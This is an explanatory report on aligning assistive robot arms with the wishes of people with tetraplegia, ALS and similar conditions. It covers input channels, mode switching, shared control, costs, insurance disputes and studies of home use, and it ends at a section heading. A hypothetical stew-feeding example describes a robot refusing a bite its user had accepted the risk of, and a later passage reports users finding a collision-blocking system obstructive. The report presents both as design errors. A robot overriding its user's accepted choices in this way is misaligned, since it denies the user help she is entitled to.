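# Value alignment for assistive robots serving people with severe motor disabilities

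## The people, the robots and what alignment means here

Assistive robots for people with severe motor disabilities do some of the work of an arm and a hand, such as carrying food to the mouth, holding a cup, pressing a lift button or scratching an itch. Their users have little or no functional use of their arms and hands, for example because of a spinal cord injury in the neck or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). In this setting, value alignment means that the robot acts on what its user wants. The robot has only one user, who is usually in the same room and generally knows quite well what she wants. But she lacks an easy way to tell the robot what she wants, stop it or undo its mistakes.

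### The users and what they need

Damage to the spinal cord in the neck causes tetraplegia, the partial or complete loss of movement or feeling in all four limbs and the trunk. *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living* (Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a Swiss trial of a robot arm, reports that about 15.4 million people worldwide live with a spinal cord injury of some kind. Other users have conditions that affect them differently. ALS destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles, so a person who can push a joystick now may be unable to next year. Muscular dystrophy weakens the muscles, usually over a longer period. Cerebral palsy dates from before birth or soon after and often causes involuntary movements, while the symptoms of multiple sclerosis can come and go. A robot that suits one of these people may be useless to another, and one that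 suits a person with ALS will not suit them for long.

People with severe motor disabilities often have intact cognition. A spinal cord injury does not itself damage the brain, and although ALS, cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis can impair thinking, in many people they do not. Outsiders easily mistake trouble with speaking for trouble with understanding. Henry Evans, who has tetraplegia and does not speak, co-founded the group Robots for Humanity and has advised a robot manufacturer for years. A robot's designers need to find out what users like him have already decided, not guess what would be good for them.

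These users mostly need help with activities of daily living, the basic self-care tasks such as eating, drinking, washing and dressing. *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fosbrooke, Riguzzi and Raab, 2025) notes that people with tetraplegia often rank arm and hand function above walking, and above bladder, bowel and sexual function. For *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, researchers at nine ALS centres in Germany asked 85 patients what they would want a robot arm for. Handling objects came first, at 89%, but movements close to the body, pressing buttons, serving drinks and opening doors and cabinets all fell between 85% and 88%. These nearly equal figures suggest that the patients wanted something close to a general-purpose arm. The Swiss focus groups of Fosbrooke, Riguzzi and Raab raised smaller, more specific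 wishes: to eat a meal while it is still warm, to blow one's nose, to put on make-up, to scratch one's face.

Today other people do these things. Swiss residents with a spinal cord injury receive an average of 27 hours of care a week, which would cost about 60,000 Swiss francs (US $78,000) a year if someone paid for all of it. The arrangement is tiring for both carers and the people they help. Pascher (2024), in *An Interaction Design for AI-enhanced Assistive Human-Robot Collaboration*, notes that people who need care grow weary of an assistant's constant presence, and that even a few hours alone can improve their lives.

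Research does not closely match these needs. Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024), in *Physically Assistive Robots*, screened 1,981 papers from leading robotics and accessibility venues and kept the 87 that tested a mobile robot or robot arm meant to physically help disabled or older people. These papers focus mainly on getting about, feeding, and fetching and moving objects. Dressing, bathing, grooming and managing medicines, where many people need help, received proportionately little attention. Half of the 87 papers involved no disabled participants, and only 14 included a formative study, which asks what users need before engineers settle the design.

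### The robots and what they cost

The simplest class is the table-mounted feeder, a small arm that only feeds the user, from a plate someone else has filled. With Obi, the best-documented example here, users choose a food and call for a spoonful by pressing switches with any part of the body they can move. A state insurer recorded a price of $7,700 for an Obi in late 2024, and the retailer eSpecial Needs' *Obi 3 Robotic Feeding Device* page lists the newest version at $12,950. In *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device*, Fairman, Osal and colleagues (2026) describe a one-week home trial in which all 15 users who completed it fed themselves better than before. They recorded no injuries or malfunctions. The device's maker is among the authors, and 8 of the 50 people who enrolled (users, carers and clinicians together) did not complete the follow-up survey.

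Three wheelchair-mounted arms have reached the market: the Bateo, the iARM and the Jaco. Users operate the Jaco with the controls that already drive their chair, such as a joystick, a head array or a sip-and-puff straw. It can open doors, pick up dropped things and adjust the user's limbs. Futurism reported its price as $35,000 some years ago, when American insurers did not pay for it. A newer Swiss prototype, which adds a camera and object recognition to an arm from the same manufacturer, costs about 50,000 francs (US $55,000) before customisation, maintenance and insurance. A later section describes what people have done with such arms at home.

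Mobile manipulators carry an arm on a wheeled base, so they can fetch a drink from another room or close the blinds while the user stays in bed. They used to be far too expensive for a household. The PR2, a large research robot, cost about $400,000, according to IEEE Entrepreneurship. Hello Robot now sells its Stretch 4, a slim machine with a telescoping arm, for $29,950, mainly to researchers and developers, and has piloted Stretch robots with people who have severe mobility impairments. In the company's announcement, Evans describes the robot as his only means of interacting with his physical surroundings. Humanoids are starting to undercut that price. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports on 1X's Neo, which still needs help with its chores. The main objection to a humanoid in this setting is that a robot on two legs can trip,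 which ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) notes is a danger to a person with limited mobility.

Care robots that dress, wash or groom a person remain laboratory systems. Researchers have used Baxter, a two-armed humanoid robot, to help people with upper-body impairments into sleeveless jackets while keeping the forces low. Shaving, hair brushing and bathing are at a similarly early stage. No such robot is on sale, but judging by the price of research hardware, one could cost roughly $30,000 if built on a Stretch and $400,000 if built on a PR2, before safety engineering. Lifting a person is harder still. None of the robots in the 87 papers helped a person out of bed or onto a toilet, tasks that may need special machinery outside the scope of that review. The Swiss focus groups also counted transfers among the things a wheelchair-mounted arm cannot do.

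### Three layers of alignment

What the user wants has three layers, and a robot can be right about one and wrong about another.

The goal of the moment is what she wants now, such as the cup, a piece of potato or the door open. It changes from minute to minute, and she has to convey it each time. A lasting preference is how she wants the robot to behave across tasks, such as how fast it moves or how close it comes. She can set it once, or software can learn it. Accepted risk is how much danger she is willing to tolerate to get the task done. Disability advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for the principle that disabled people are entitled to take reasonable risks as others do.

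In a hypothetical example, a robot feeds stew to a woman with a high spinal cord injury while she eats with a friend. She selects a piece of potato, and the robot brings it to her lips while she is in the middle of a sentence. The robot has her goal right but her preference wrong, since in company she likes to finish talking before she eats. The software learns this and starts to wait until she turns towards the fork. She then selects a large piece of beef, but the robot does not pick it up because its designers have limited the size of a bite. She knows that she sometimes coughs on beef and decided long ago that it was worth it. The robot now has her goal and preference right, but it is wrong about the risk she accepts. A robot could also make the opposite error by offering big pieces at a brisk pace to someone who is frightened of choking.

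The preferences in this story are realistic. Nanavati and colleagues cite studies in which people's preferences for bite size, bite timing, and the speed and path of the fork varied with their impairment, their tastes and who they were eating with. A researcher who counted bites delivered would have counted the interruption as a success. Earlier studies have shown that users do not always want the robot to maximise whatever the experiment measures, though engineers tend to assume they do. Nanavati and colleagues therefore ask researchers to justify each measure by what users prefer.

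### Why mistakes cost more here

Any home robot will sometimes misjudge what its owner wants. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, offer a way to count the damage. They compare what happens with the robot present to what would have happened without it, and score the robot by

ΔV − ΔC

where ΔV is the change in the value of the goals that get done and ΔC is the change in the cost of doing them, mostly the person's own effort. A helpful action raises ΔV or lowers ΔC. A wrong one raises ΔC, because the person has to undo it. The effect can be large: when Patel and Chernova tested earlier methods with a simulated user who adapted to the robot, some of the methods created more work than they saved.

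Their framework concerns households in general, and a severe motor disability raises both of its terms, the value of the robot's help and the effort of correcting it. A user who is alone can't get the cup from the table without the robot, so its help is worth a great deal. If it brings the phone instead, someone with full use of their hands can put the phone down and reach for the cup, but a joystick user has to steer the arm back, open the gripper, withdraw and start again, perhaps with a hand that tires after a few minutes. She may well give up and take the phone. Software that learns from corrections would then record a success and repeat the mistake.

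The robot also works in contact with a person who cannot move away. A fault in a feeding robot can lead to choking or cuts, and a person who cannot lift an arm cannot push the fork aside. Spasticity, the involuntary tightening of muscles, can also jerk a user's limb into the path of the robot's arm. Participants in the Swiss focus groups worried about this and about how helpless a user would be in an emergency.

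Other people's wishes also affect whether someone gets an assistive robot. In December 2024 MassHealth, the Medicaid programme of Massachusetts, refused to buy an Obi feeding robot for an applicant with quadriplegic cerebral palsy. Her mother told the appeal hearing that the robot would give her daughter some independence and that her daughter could work its switches with her head. The agency replied that it already paid a personal care attendant to feed her, that she might choke because she had difficulty swallowing, and that a carer would have to set up the device and supervise the meal anyway. The regulation's test of medical necessity does not mention independence. The hearing officer upheld the refusal because the applicant already had help with feeding and her family had not yet asked her primary insurer.

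Other funders apply different criteria. California's Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, has covered robot arms since September 2024. According to Disability Rights California's *How To Get Medi-Cal To Cover An Assistive Robotic Arm*, its conditions include that the arm must improve the person's ability to meet daily needs, that the person must be willing to use it, and that no cheaper equipment may do the job as well. Swiss insurers look mainly at how much paid care an arm would replace. That criterion is uncomfortable for users, since they may want the arm in addition to their carers. Participants in the focus groups run by Fosbrooke and colleagues insisted that users should not lose other services by accepting an arm, and one participant feared seeing fewer people. Defining alignment by the user's wishes means taking the user's side in such disputes, but the other parties still matter because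 they often decide whether the user gets a robot at all.

### From direct control to full automation

How much the user must convey depends on how much the software does. The following example, which later sections also use, illustrates the options. A woman in a power wheelchair has a robot arm and a joystick. On the table in front of her, a cup and a phone stand close together on the left, and a pair of glasses lies alone on the right. She wants the cup. The software can detect all three objects but not which one she wants.

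Nanavati and colleagues follow an established framework that divides a task into sensing, planning and acting, and asks who does each. For the cup, the main arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | What the user does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Watches the arm, works out a path, steers every movement and closes the gripper | Converts joystick signals into motion of the arm |
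| Shared control during the movement | Steers roughly towards the cup | Estimates the target, then adjusts the path and lines up the gripper |
| Shared control by selection | Picks the cup on a screen, and can stop the arm | Locates the cup, plans the reach and carries it out |
| Full automation | Nothing, unless she intervenes | Decides that she wants a drink and brings the cup |

Shared control, which many papers call shared autonomy, is any scheme in which the user and software both determine the robot's motion. These schemes vary widely in how much they automate. The Swiss prototype is one of the more automated ones. Its software recognises objects using a camera near the gripper, and the arm then approaches and grasps the chosen object semi-autonomously. Some drinking robots leave the user in control of only one delicate part of the task, tilting the glass.

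The table does not distinguish robots that choose their own goals from those that move entirely by themselves but wait for the user to name the goal. Patel and Chernova reserve the term "unprompted" for robots that receive no goal and must work out what needs doing. In their view, only this arrangement fully spares people the effort of delegating. That is attractive for a user who finds every command laborious, but it also means the software chooses the immediate goal, which the user is best placed to know.

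With shared control during the movement, the software can't tell from her first push on the joystick which object she wants. She pushes forward and to the left, which makes the glasses an unlikely target but fits the phone as well as the cup. If the software waits, she has to do most of the steering herself, but if it guesses the phone and begins to help, she has to steer against the arm to get her drink.

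## How users send commands through limited inputs

A user's input channel is the device or signal through which she commands the robot. A joystick sends only two numbers at a time, but a robot arm needs six or seven, so a user's first push could mean that she wants the cup or the phone. Many people with severe motor disabilities have even more limited inputs, such as one switch, a straw, or a few muscles that still respond. The less information the channel carries, the more the software has to guess what the user wants.

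### The input channels

A two-axis joystick sends its sideways and forward-back tilt many times a second, so the user can steer continuously and vary the speed. The one supplied with the Jaco adds a third axis, twist. People with some hand function use a joystick by hand, and others work a small one with the chin, mouth or tongue. Typical errors come from tilting the joystick in slightly the wrong direction or from an unsteady hand.

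A single switch sends only a press, so it is used with scanning, in which a screen highlights the options in turn and the user presses when the right one lights up. With four options lit for a second each, a selection takes about 2.5 seconds on average. If the user presses late, the next option is selected, and if they miss the press, they must wait a whole cycle. But almost anyone can use a single switch, since one reliable movement of a toe or an eyebrow is enough.

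A sip-and-puff device measures the pressure in a straw. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall used one to control a Jaco robot arm with four breath commands. A soft puff or sip moved the arm one way or the other along a single dimension, and a hard puff or sip changed the dimension. The device suits people who cannot move their arms but control their breath and lips well. The obvious error is to puff too hard when trying to move the arm, which changes the dimension instead.

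Head arrays put switches in the headrest, while motion sensors on the head or body can send two or more continuous signals. In *An Evolution of Assistive Robot Control to Meet End-User Ability*, Thompson, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2024) aim to control all six dimensions of hand movement with sensors on the shoulders and upper arms. Three men with neck injuries kept about 74% of the motion that uninjured people showed in those areas. But when four uninjured people moved their shoulders freely, the recordings contained only about 2.7 independent dimensions, so the researchers had to prompt six specific movements. So far, one uninjured man has steered an arm this way. He found it harder as the researchers enabled the fourth and fifth dimensions, and the sixth made no difference because none of his targets required it. Nobody yet knows whether an injured person could control all six.

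Gaze trackers detect where on a screen or in a room the user is looking, and usually treat a look that lasts half a second to a second as a selection. They are fast, and they suit many people with advanced ALS, who can often still move their eyes after losing most other movement. But people also look at things they don't want to select. A user who is watching the fork approach her mouth cannot easily use her eyes to give commands, and a tracker that is slightly off will select the phone instead of the cup beside it. Sunlight and involuntary head movements make tracking less accurate.

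Electromyography (EMG) picks up the electrical activity of muscles through the skin, even when they are too weak to move anything. Software sorts the signals into a handful of gestures and can issue a few commands a second. EMG fails when the electrodes shift or the skin changes, and it needs some remaining muscle activity, which a person with ALS may lose.

Users can send commands through brain signals without using any muscles. A cap of electrodes on the scalp requires no surgery, but the skull blurs the signals and every blink or clenched jaw disturbs them, so users mostly pick from a menu and often need several seconds for each choice. Electrodes implanted in the brain give a much clearer signal, which lets users steer in several dimensions at once, but they require brain surgery, and for now only trial participants have them.

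Speech can convey more information than the other inputs. One short phrase can pick an object out of hundreds, and users can also state preferences, which a later section covers. However, steering by voice ("left, left, stop") is slow and clumsy. Background noise and the speech impairments common in ALS and cerebral palsy make recognition less accurate. Speech is also hard to use during feeding, because the user's mouth is full much of the time.

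### How much a selection conveys

Researchers who build brain interfaces use a standard formula for the information in one selection, and it works for other channels too:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

Here B is the number of bits, N is the number of options and P is the probability that the system registers the option the user meant. The first term is what an error-free choice would carry. The other two are negative and subtract the cost of errors. For four options at 90% accuracy:

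B = 2 − 0.14 − 0.49 ≈ 1.37 bits

At one selection every two seconds, the user sends about 0.7 bits per second. The formula is exact only if the user wants every option equally often and errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Real errors are less even (a soft puff is more likely to register as a hard puff than as a sip), so the result is a rough estimate.

A robot hand needs three degrees of freedom for position, three for orientation and one for opening and closing the gripper. If the user specifies only "one way", "the other way" or "stay" for each of the seven, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible commands, so each command takes about 11 bits. At 0.7 bits a second, she would need about 16 seconds to issue one. Naming one of the three objects on the table takes 1.6 bits, or a little over two seconds. This calculation somewhat overstates the time steering takes, since she rarely wants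 to move everything at once and most of a command stays the same from one moment to the next. Still, the gap is large, and it is the main argument for letting software do at least part of the steering.

### Mode switching and what it costs

The usual way to drive an arm with too few inputs is to control a few degrees of freedom at a time. Each group is a mode, and mode switching means changing which group the input controls. The Jaco's three-axis joystick needs at least three modes: translation (moving the hand), wrist (turning it) and finger (opening and closing the gripper). To get her drink, the woman would do roughly this:

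1. In translation mode, she moves the gripper until it is near the cup.
2. She switches to wrist mode and turns the gripper to face the side of the cup.
3. She switches back to translation mode and slides the open fingers around it.
4. She switches to finger mode and closes them.
5. She switches to translation mode again, lifts the cup and brings it to her mouth.
6. She switches to wrist mode and tilts it.

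Taking one sip requires five mode switches if nothing goes wrong. The user needs at least four modes with a two-axis joystick, and seven with a sip-and-puff device that controls one dimension at a time. CPS-VO's *Learning control sharing strategies for assistive cyber-physical systems*, a project description, calls switching cumbersome with joysticks and prohibitive with one-dimensional inputs.

Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, measured how much time users spend changing control modes. Six able-bodied people used a joystick and a Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. They spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, during which the arm stood still. A switch typically took between one and three seconds, and switches did not get significantly faster over about half an hour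 and more than 100 switches per person.

Able-bodied novices are a poor substitute for people who use these arms every day, but three daily Jaco users reported similar problems. They said that simple tasks such as eating took too many movements, so they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. They also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and the same push on the joystick moves the hand in one mode but twists it in another. Some users find it difficult or impossible even to press the button that changes modes.

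Switching also changes what people do. In a second experiment, 15 people steered a dot around obstacles on a screen, using one mode for vertical movement and another for horizontal. When switching was instant, nearly all those who had the choice took a short diagonal tunnel. When the researchers added a delay of a second or two to each switch, some took a longer route that needed fewer switches. A program that learned from those paths might conclude that the user prefers the longer route, when she was only avoiding the delays. Methods that infer users' wishes from joystick data have to allow for the interface's effect on their choices.

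### Fewer switches

The simplest remedy is to choose better directions for the joystick to control. Usually, the joystick moves the robot's hand along directions fixed to the base of the arm. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ties part of the movement to the gripper instead. Tilting the joystick sideways swings the wrist to point the gripper in a new direction, pushing forward moves the hand horizontally in that direction, and twisting raises or lowers the hand. The user can therefore follow a curve, such as the path of an opening cabinet door, without leaving translation mode. Eleven non-disabled people using this method moved a banana, poured cereal and opened a cabinet 31% faster than with standard modes, with 33% fewer mode switches.

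This method is appealing because it needs no training data and doesn't have to guess the task. Its rotation mode may suit disabled users less well. In this mode, the gripper mirrors the joystick's tilt and springs back when the user lets go, so she apparently has to hold the stick in place while changing modes to keep a new angle. A person with a weak or shaky hand could find this worse than the problem the mode solves.

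Software can also change the modes. Herlant and colleagues calculated which mode would get the dot to its goal fastest from each position, and their software switched modes when the dot entered an area where a different one was faster. People felt comfortable with this and said the switches came where they would have made them. But the software had to know the goal, and the calculation becomes impractical for a full robot arm.

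*LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the calculation with a language model, GPT-4o, which has since been far surpassed. When the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, the software describes the position of the gripper and the objects in words, and the model picks a likely meaning for each of the four joystick directions. "Up", for instance, can move the hand forward, raise it, tilt it or open the gripper. If the user overrides a choice, a second model turns the correction into a rule for next time. By their third attempt at pouring water, ten young participants switched modes manually 3.9 times on average, 71% less often than with fixed modes. The reduction was 64% for putting a book on a shelf.

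The model was weakest at rotations. When the user needed to turn the gripper left or right, or roll it, the joystick offered that motion about half the time or less. Tao and colleagues did not analyse how long the tasks took, so their results don't show that fewer switches saved time. The pause is also a weakness, because a user who stops to rest a tired hand may find that the joystick controls different motions when she resumes. The participants made their corrections on a game controller, which most people with severe motor disabilities could not operate.

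Latent actions do away with modes within a familiar task. Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, start by recording demonstrations, in which someone guides the arm through tasks such as cutting tofu. At each moment the recording contains the situation c, such as the position of the arm, and the seven-dimensional motion a. One half of a neural network, the encoder, squeezes the motion into two numbers, z. The other half, the decoder φ, tries to rebuild the full motion from those two numbers and the situation. Training minimises

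‖a − φ(z, c)‖² + λ · KL[N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1)]

The first term is the error in the rebuilt motion. The second penalises codes that stray from a standard bell curve, which helps small changes on the joystick produce small changes in the motion. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. After training, the two joystick numbers replace z, and the decoder turns them into motion of the whole arm. Because the decoder also takes in the situation, pushing right can move the fork towards the tofu when the fork is far away and slice the tofu when the fork is just above it.

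Using latent actions learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations, 11 people made a mock apple pie faster and with less joystick work than with standard control, though they did not clearly prefer the new method. Two disabled men with years of experience using robot arms then tried it from home by video link. Each took more than five minutes to skewer a marshmallow and dip it in icing and sprinkles with his usual kind of control, and less than two with latent actions. The software also helped steer towards likely targets in that test, so the time saved can't all be attributed to latent actions. One of the men said he wasn't sure at first what the joystick directions meant, but that it became intuitive within a minute or two.

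A learned mapping covers only the motions in its demonstrations. If nobody ever showed the arm pushing a plate away, there may be no joystick direction for that motion, so the user can't command it. Losey and colleagues would have her do the new task with standard control, then retrain the model on what she did. They also reward the model during training for keeping every known goal within reach, so that she can change her mind halfway. *Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation* (Karamcheti, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) added information about where objects are, which lets the method handle new layouts. Wang and colleagues object that such methods mostly don't specify how the user would switch from one task's learned motions to another's. That would bring back a kind of mode switching, which seems to be the bigger obstacle for a general-purpose arm.

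### Muscle sensing at home

In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested a new input method for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man with clinically complete quadriplegia from a neck injury 19 years earlier. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to bend or turn his wrists, a small neural network recognised the gestures from his muscle activity and used them to drive a Stretch robot. He used his voice to change modes, switch gesture control on and off, and name objects for the robot to line up with.

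Over the 12 days he attempted 11 tasks, including drinking from a cup, wiping his face, fetching an energy drink from the kitchen and photographing his aquarium. One of them, opening a door, involved a joystick. In the final week, tasks took 2 to 12.5 minutes, and with practice the time for the drinking task fell by about 33 seconds a day. Software that helped with navigation and alignment cut the trip to the kitchen from 738 seconds to an average of 517, although that comparison is based on three trips.

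The sleeves also illustrate the formula. At first each hand had five gestures, counting rest, and the network's accuracy on the weaker right hand was only 76.6%. When the researchers cut that hand to three gestures, accuracy rose to 98%. By the formula, this change raised the information in each right-hand selection from about 1.07 bits to 1.42. It also spared him many unwanted movements.

To prevent false triggers, the software smoothed the signal and acted only when at least 6 of the last 11 readings agreed. This lowered the false-positive rate from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left hand and from 8.3% to 0.5% on the right, but added a delay of roughly a quarter to half a second. This trade-off works well for steering but less well for an emergency stop.

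Most of the failures were mundane. The sleeves slipped or their contact with the skin changed, so the researchers typically had to retrain the network twice a day, which took about half an hour in total. After a sleepless night, the man missed several of the cues. The object detector once mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which added more than a minute, and he learned to ask for the "cup with lid". More seriously, a steering error made the arm touch his torso. He was not hurt, but the collision monitor covered only the robot's wheeled base, so he had to watch the arm himself. A researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot. The study shows that the channel can work in a home for one user with constant technical support, but not that a family could run it.

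### Implanted brain interfaces

Of the inputs covered here, only implants might one day match the robot arm's degrees of freedom. In the early 2010s, a paralysed woman at the University of Pittsburgh used implants to steer a robot arm in seven dimensions at once. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) reports that a participant with implants reacted in laboratory tests at least as fast and as precisely as able-bodied people using a computer mouse, and went on to drive a car remotely.

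Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, is now trying this with assistive arms. Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm* reports that Alex, a man with a spinal cord injury, was the first Neuralink participant to operate one. The trial's public record, *CONVOY*, listed three participants in May 2026, all invited. Health Exec's *Neuralink users reveal power to move robotic arms, play video games* describes another user moving an arm, but notes that the company had not fully disclosed its results. Without task times and error rates, nobody can tell whether these users do better than the man with the sleeves.

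The old worry that implants stop working after a year or two now looks less serious. Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, found that most of the electrode arrays in 14 people continued to pick up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. Home use has also begun, though for speech. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports on a 2026 study that tested an implant in a participant's house. Some people may not need the robot. National Geographic's *He Lost His Sense of Touch in a Spinal Cord Injury* (2026) describes a paralysed man whose implants help him grasp things and feed himself with his own hand.

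### When the signal is not what the user meant

Every channel sometimes delivers a command that the user did not intend, and the fix depends on the cause. Tremor adds a fast wobble to the signal, which software can remove by averaging over a short time, though this adds some delay. A spasm produces a strong, sustained signal that looks deliberate, so averaging doesn't remove it. Fatigue gradually makes the user's puffs weaker and her tilts smaller, until thresholds that suited her in the morning no longer work in the afternoon. A cough into the straw, a stray glance or a voice on the television can also activate a command by accident. Designers guard against this by making the user hold a command for a moment, or by letting her switch the channel off when she isn't using it.

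Brenna Argall's group at Northwestern University goes further and models how each person's commands go wrong. Suppose that one user's soft puffs register as hard 20% of the time, while her real hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time. She is halfway through a movement, where she makes nine soft puffs for every hard one. A hard puff now registers. The chance that she meant a soft one is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

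so software that takes the reading at face value would be wrong two times out of three.

For the real system, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues first recorded the breath commands each participant produced when a screen prompted specific ones. Because people also misremember the controls, they then showed the participant a robot movement and asked which command would produce it. During use, the software predicts where each command would move the arm and lets the command through unchanged unless the arm would hit a known object. In that case, it treats the command as a mistake and estimates the intended one from the user's own error pattern and the timing of their last command. It substitutes the estimated command if its confidence in the estimate is high enough, and otherwise blocks the movement.

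Two people with spinal cord injuries used the system to take a cup from a shelf and put it on a table. Neither had any collisions with the system's help, whereas without it one had up to two per attempt and the other had five or six. The second participant's average time also fell by about 29%, to just under six minutes, although he completed only one of his two attempts both with and without help. The sample is very small, and total mode switches rose for both participants, perhaps because the software's own corrections included switches.

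Both participants found the robot obstructive, possibly in part because of the rule that treats any command leading to a collision as a mistake. That assumption is usually right for a cup on a narrow shelf, but a user may intend contact when she pushes a door open with the gripper or nudges the phone aside to reach her drink.

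## What manually driven wheelchair-mounted arms have shown in daily use

With the wheelchair-mounted arms that people already own, the user commands every motion. The arm doesn't infer what she wants, so it won't bring the phone when she wants the cup unless she steers it there, but controlling it takes effort. Some people have lived with such an arm for years, and their experience shows how much effort they will accept and what they want in return. A more automated arm has to offer a better trade-off.

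### From the Manus to the Jaco

The Manus, a Dutch arm, dates from the 1980s. The Dutch company Exact Dynamics makes its successor, the iARM, and the Canadian company Kinova launched the Jaco in 2008, according to *Benefits Of Jaco Robotic Arm On Independent Living And Social Participation*. The iARM and the Jaco both have six degrees of freedom, not counting the fingers, and reach about 90 cm. Kinova's *Robotic arm* page lists the Jaco's weight as 5.2 kg and its payload as 1.6 kg, about the weight of a full 1.5-litre bottle of water.

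The Jaco arm sits on one side of the wheelchair and runs off the chair's battery. The user switches the chair's control from driving to the arm, then steers the arm one mode at a time. The arm is deliberately slow. A Kinova manager told IEEE Spectrum that the company's research arms can move faster partly because they might never touch anyone, while the Jaco has to touch its user.

Most early studies were small and short. Beaudoin, Lettre and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of robot arms on wheelchairs or desks, published between 1983 and 2014, in *Impacts of robotic arm use on individuals with upper extremity disabilities*. Nearly half were case studies, and only one covered several years of use. The average quality score was 8.8 out of 15, and the reviewers rated the level of evidence as low. In one study, users of the Manus arm reported more independence and a better quality of life than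 non-users, although someone still had to set up the tasks for them.

Two of the studies estimated that an arm could save 1.3 to 3 hours of human help a day. The lower figure is for the Jaco. *The use of robotic arms for individuals with severe upper-limb disabilities* (Fortin-Bédard, Atigossou and colleagues, 2025) cites the same research for a possible 41% cut in caregiving time. In that research, 31 potential users tried the arm on set tasks such as pouring water into a cup, so the figure is a forecast, not a measurement from people's homes.

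### Daily use by people with ALS

*User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, a German study, also reports what people with ALS did with a Jaco once they had one. Of the 85 patients who had described their wishes, 32 received an arm, and 14 of those answered a second survey after at least three months. Ten of the 14 (71.4%) used the arm daily and the other four used it several times a week.

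| Task | Wanted beforehand (85 patients) | Used the arm for it (14 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 89% | 79% |
| Serving drinks | 86% | 79% |
| Movements close to the body, such as scratching | 88% | 71% |
| Pressing buttons | 87% | 71% |
| Opening doors and cabinets | 85% | 64% |

Actual use was lower than expected in every row, but each of the 14 users represents about seven percentage points, so the gap for drinks is only one person. Nine of the 14 also used the arm to serve food.

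None of them prepared meals with it, and the researchers don't explain why. Cooking takes a long chain of movements, and these users had very little arm function left, so they may have found it too much work. Cooking with the arm is possible, as other users have shown.

All 14 participants said they felt safe using the arm and were satisfied with its reliability, though the study's scale counts a score as low as 4 out of 10 as "safe". Nine would strongly recommend the arm, four were lukewarm and one would not recommend it.

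These good results come from a heavily filtered group. To get an arm, a patient first had to be able to operate one. A provider then ran a trial, usually filming it to convince the insurer that the arm was feasible and useful, so anyone who did badly was likely to drop out then. Delivery took 230 days on average, a long time for someone with ALS. Of the 53 patients who never got an arm, 16 were no longer suited to it or lacked the technical requirements, 15 were refused by their insurer, 11 changed their minds and 11 died.

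Eighteen of the 32 recipients did not answer the second survey. The researchers collected answers at clinic visits and suggest that some patients had died or become too ill to travel. If none of the 18 used the arm every day, the share of daily users would fall from 71% to 31%. The true figure is probably between the two. The survey shows that the arm can work very well for some people with ALS, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

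### Years with a Jaco

*Long-term use of the JACO robotic arm* (Beaudoin, Lettre and colleagues, 2019) studied seven people who had used the arm for at least six months. The users did better on an adapted test of arm function with the Jaco than without it, and most were satisfied with it. Five family caregivers noticed only slight effects on their own lives. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025) reports that these users, unlike the German patients, commonly prepared meals with the arm, as well as eating and drinking with it.

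A larger, more informative follow-up found less favorable results. For *Social impact of the JACO wheelchair-mounted robotic arm*, Atigossou, Faieta and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 users in Quebec and 11 of their caregivers, all of them parents. The users had owned or borrowed their arms for four years on average, and some for as long as eight.

One user said that drinking a coffee takes an hour when somebody else holds the cup, and less with the arm, because the user can drink at their own pace. Parents described dropping a son or daughter off at the cinema or a restaurant and driving home. One parent estimated that their child still needed help with 80 to 85% of things, but said that "the small 15% is worth 100%". Another parent's main worry had been that their child couldn't reach a phone in an emergency, and the arm ended that worry.

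For others, the arm changed very little. Some parents kept handing things to the user because it was easier, and one user still asked other people to open doors, out of habit. The arm could not dress or bathe anyone. One user couldn't stay alone even with the arm, because the ventilator might fail. The arm also got in the way when someone lifted the user out of the chair or pulled a sweater over the user's head, and one parent sometimes bumped it when bringing a fork to the user's mouth.

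The scores were also mixed. Users and caregivers rated how much the arm affected caregivers' sense that the user was safe alone, on a scale from 0 to 10. Users gave an average of 5.5 and caregivers 6.1, with wide variation. Both groups gave low scores (2.9 and 4.3) for its contribution to keeping the user out of residential care. Most caregivers reported little or no relief from their burden, and 18 of the 21 users still had paid carers.

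This is far less than a 41% cut in caregiving time. One likely reason is that people use the arm for many things they had no paid help with before, such as drinking slowly or picking up something they drop in the cinema. A funder who measures only saved caregiving hours will miss most of the benefit.

The sample came from Kinova's customer list, and two of the researchers had funding from a partnership that included the company. Of the 31 users considered, only one refused outright, but the researchers could not reach eight. They acknowledge they may have missed people who disliked the arm or had given it up. Still, the participants complained freely, which makes their praise easier to believe.

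### Devin Hamilton and the question of who pays

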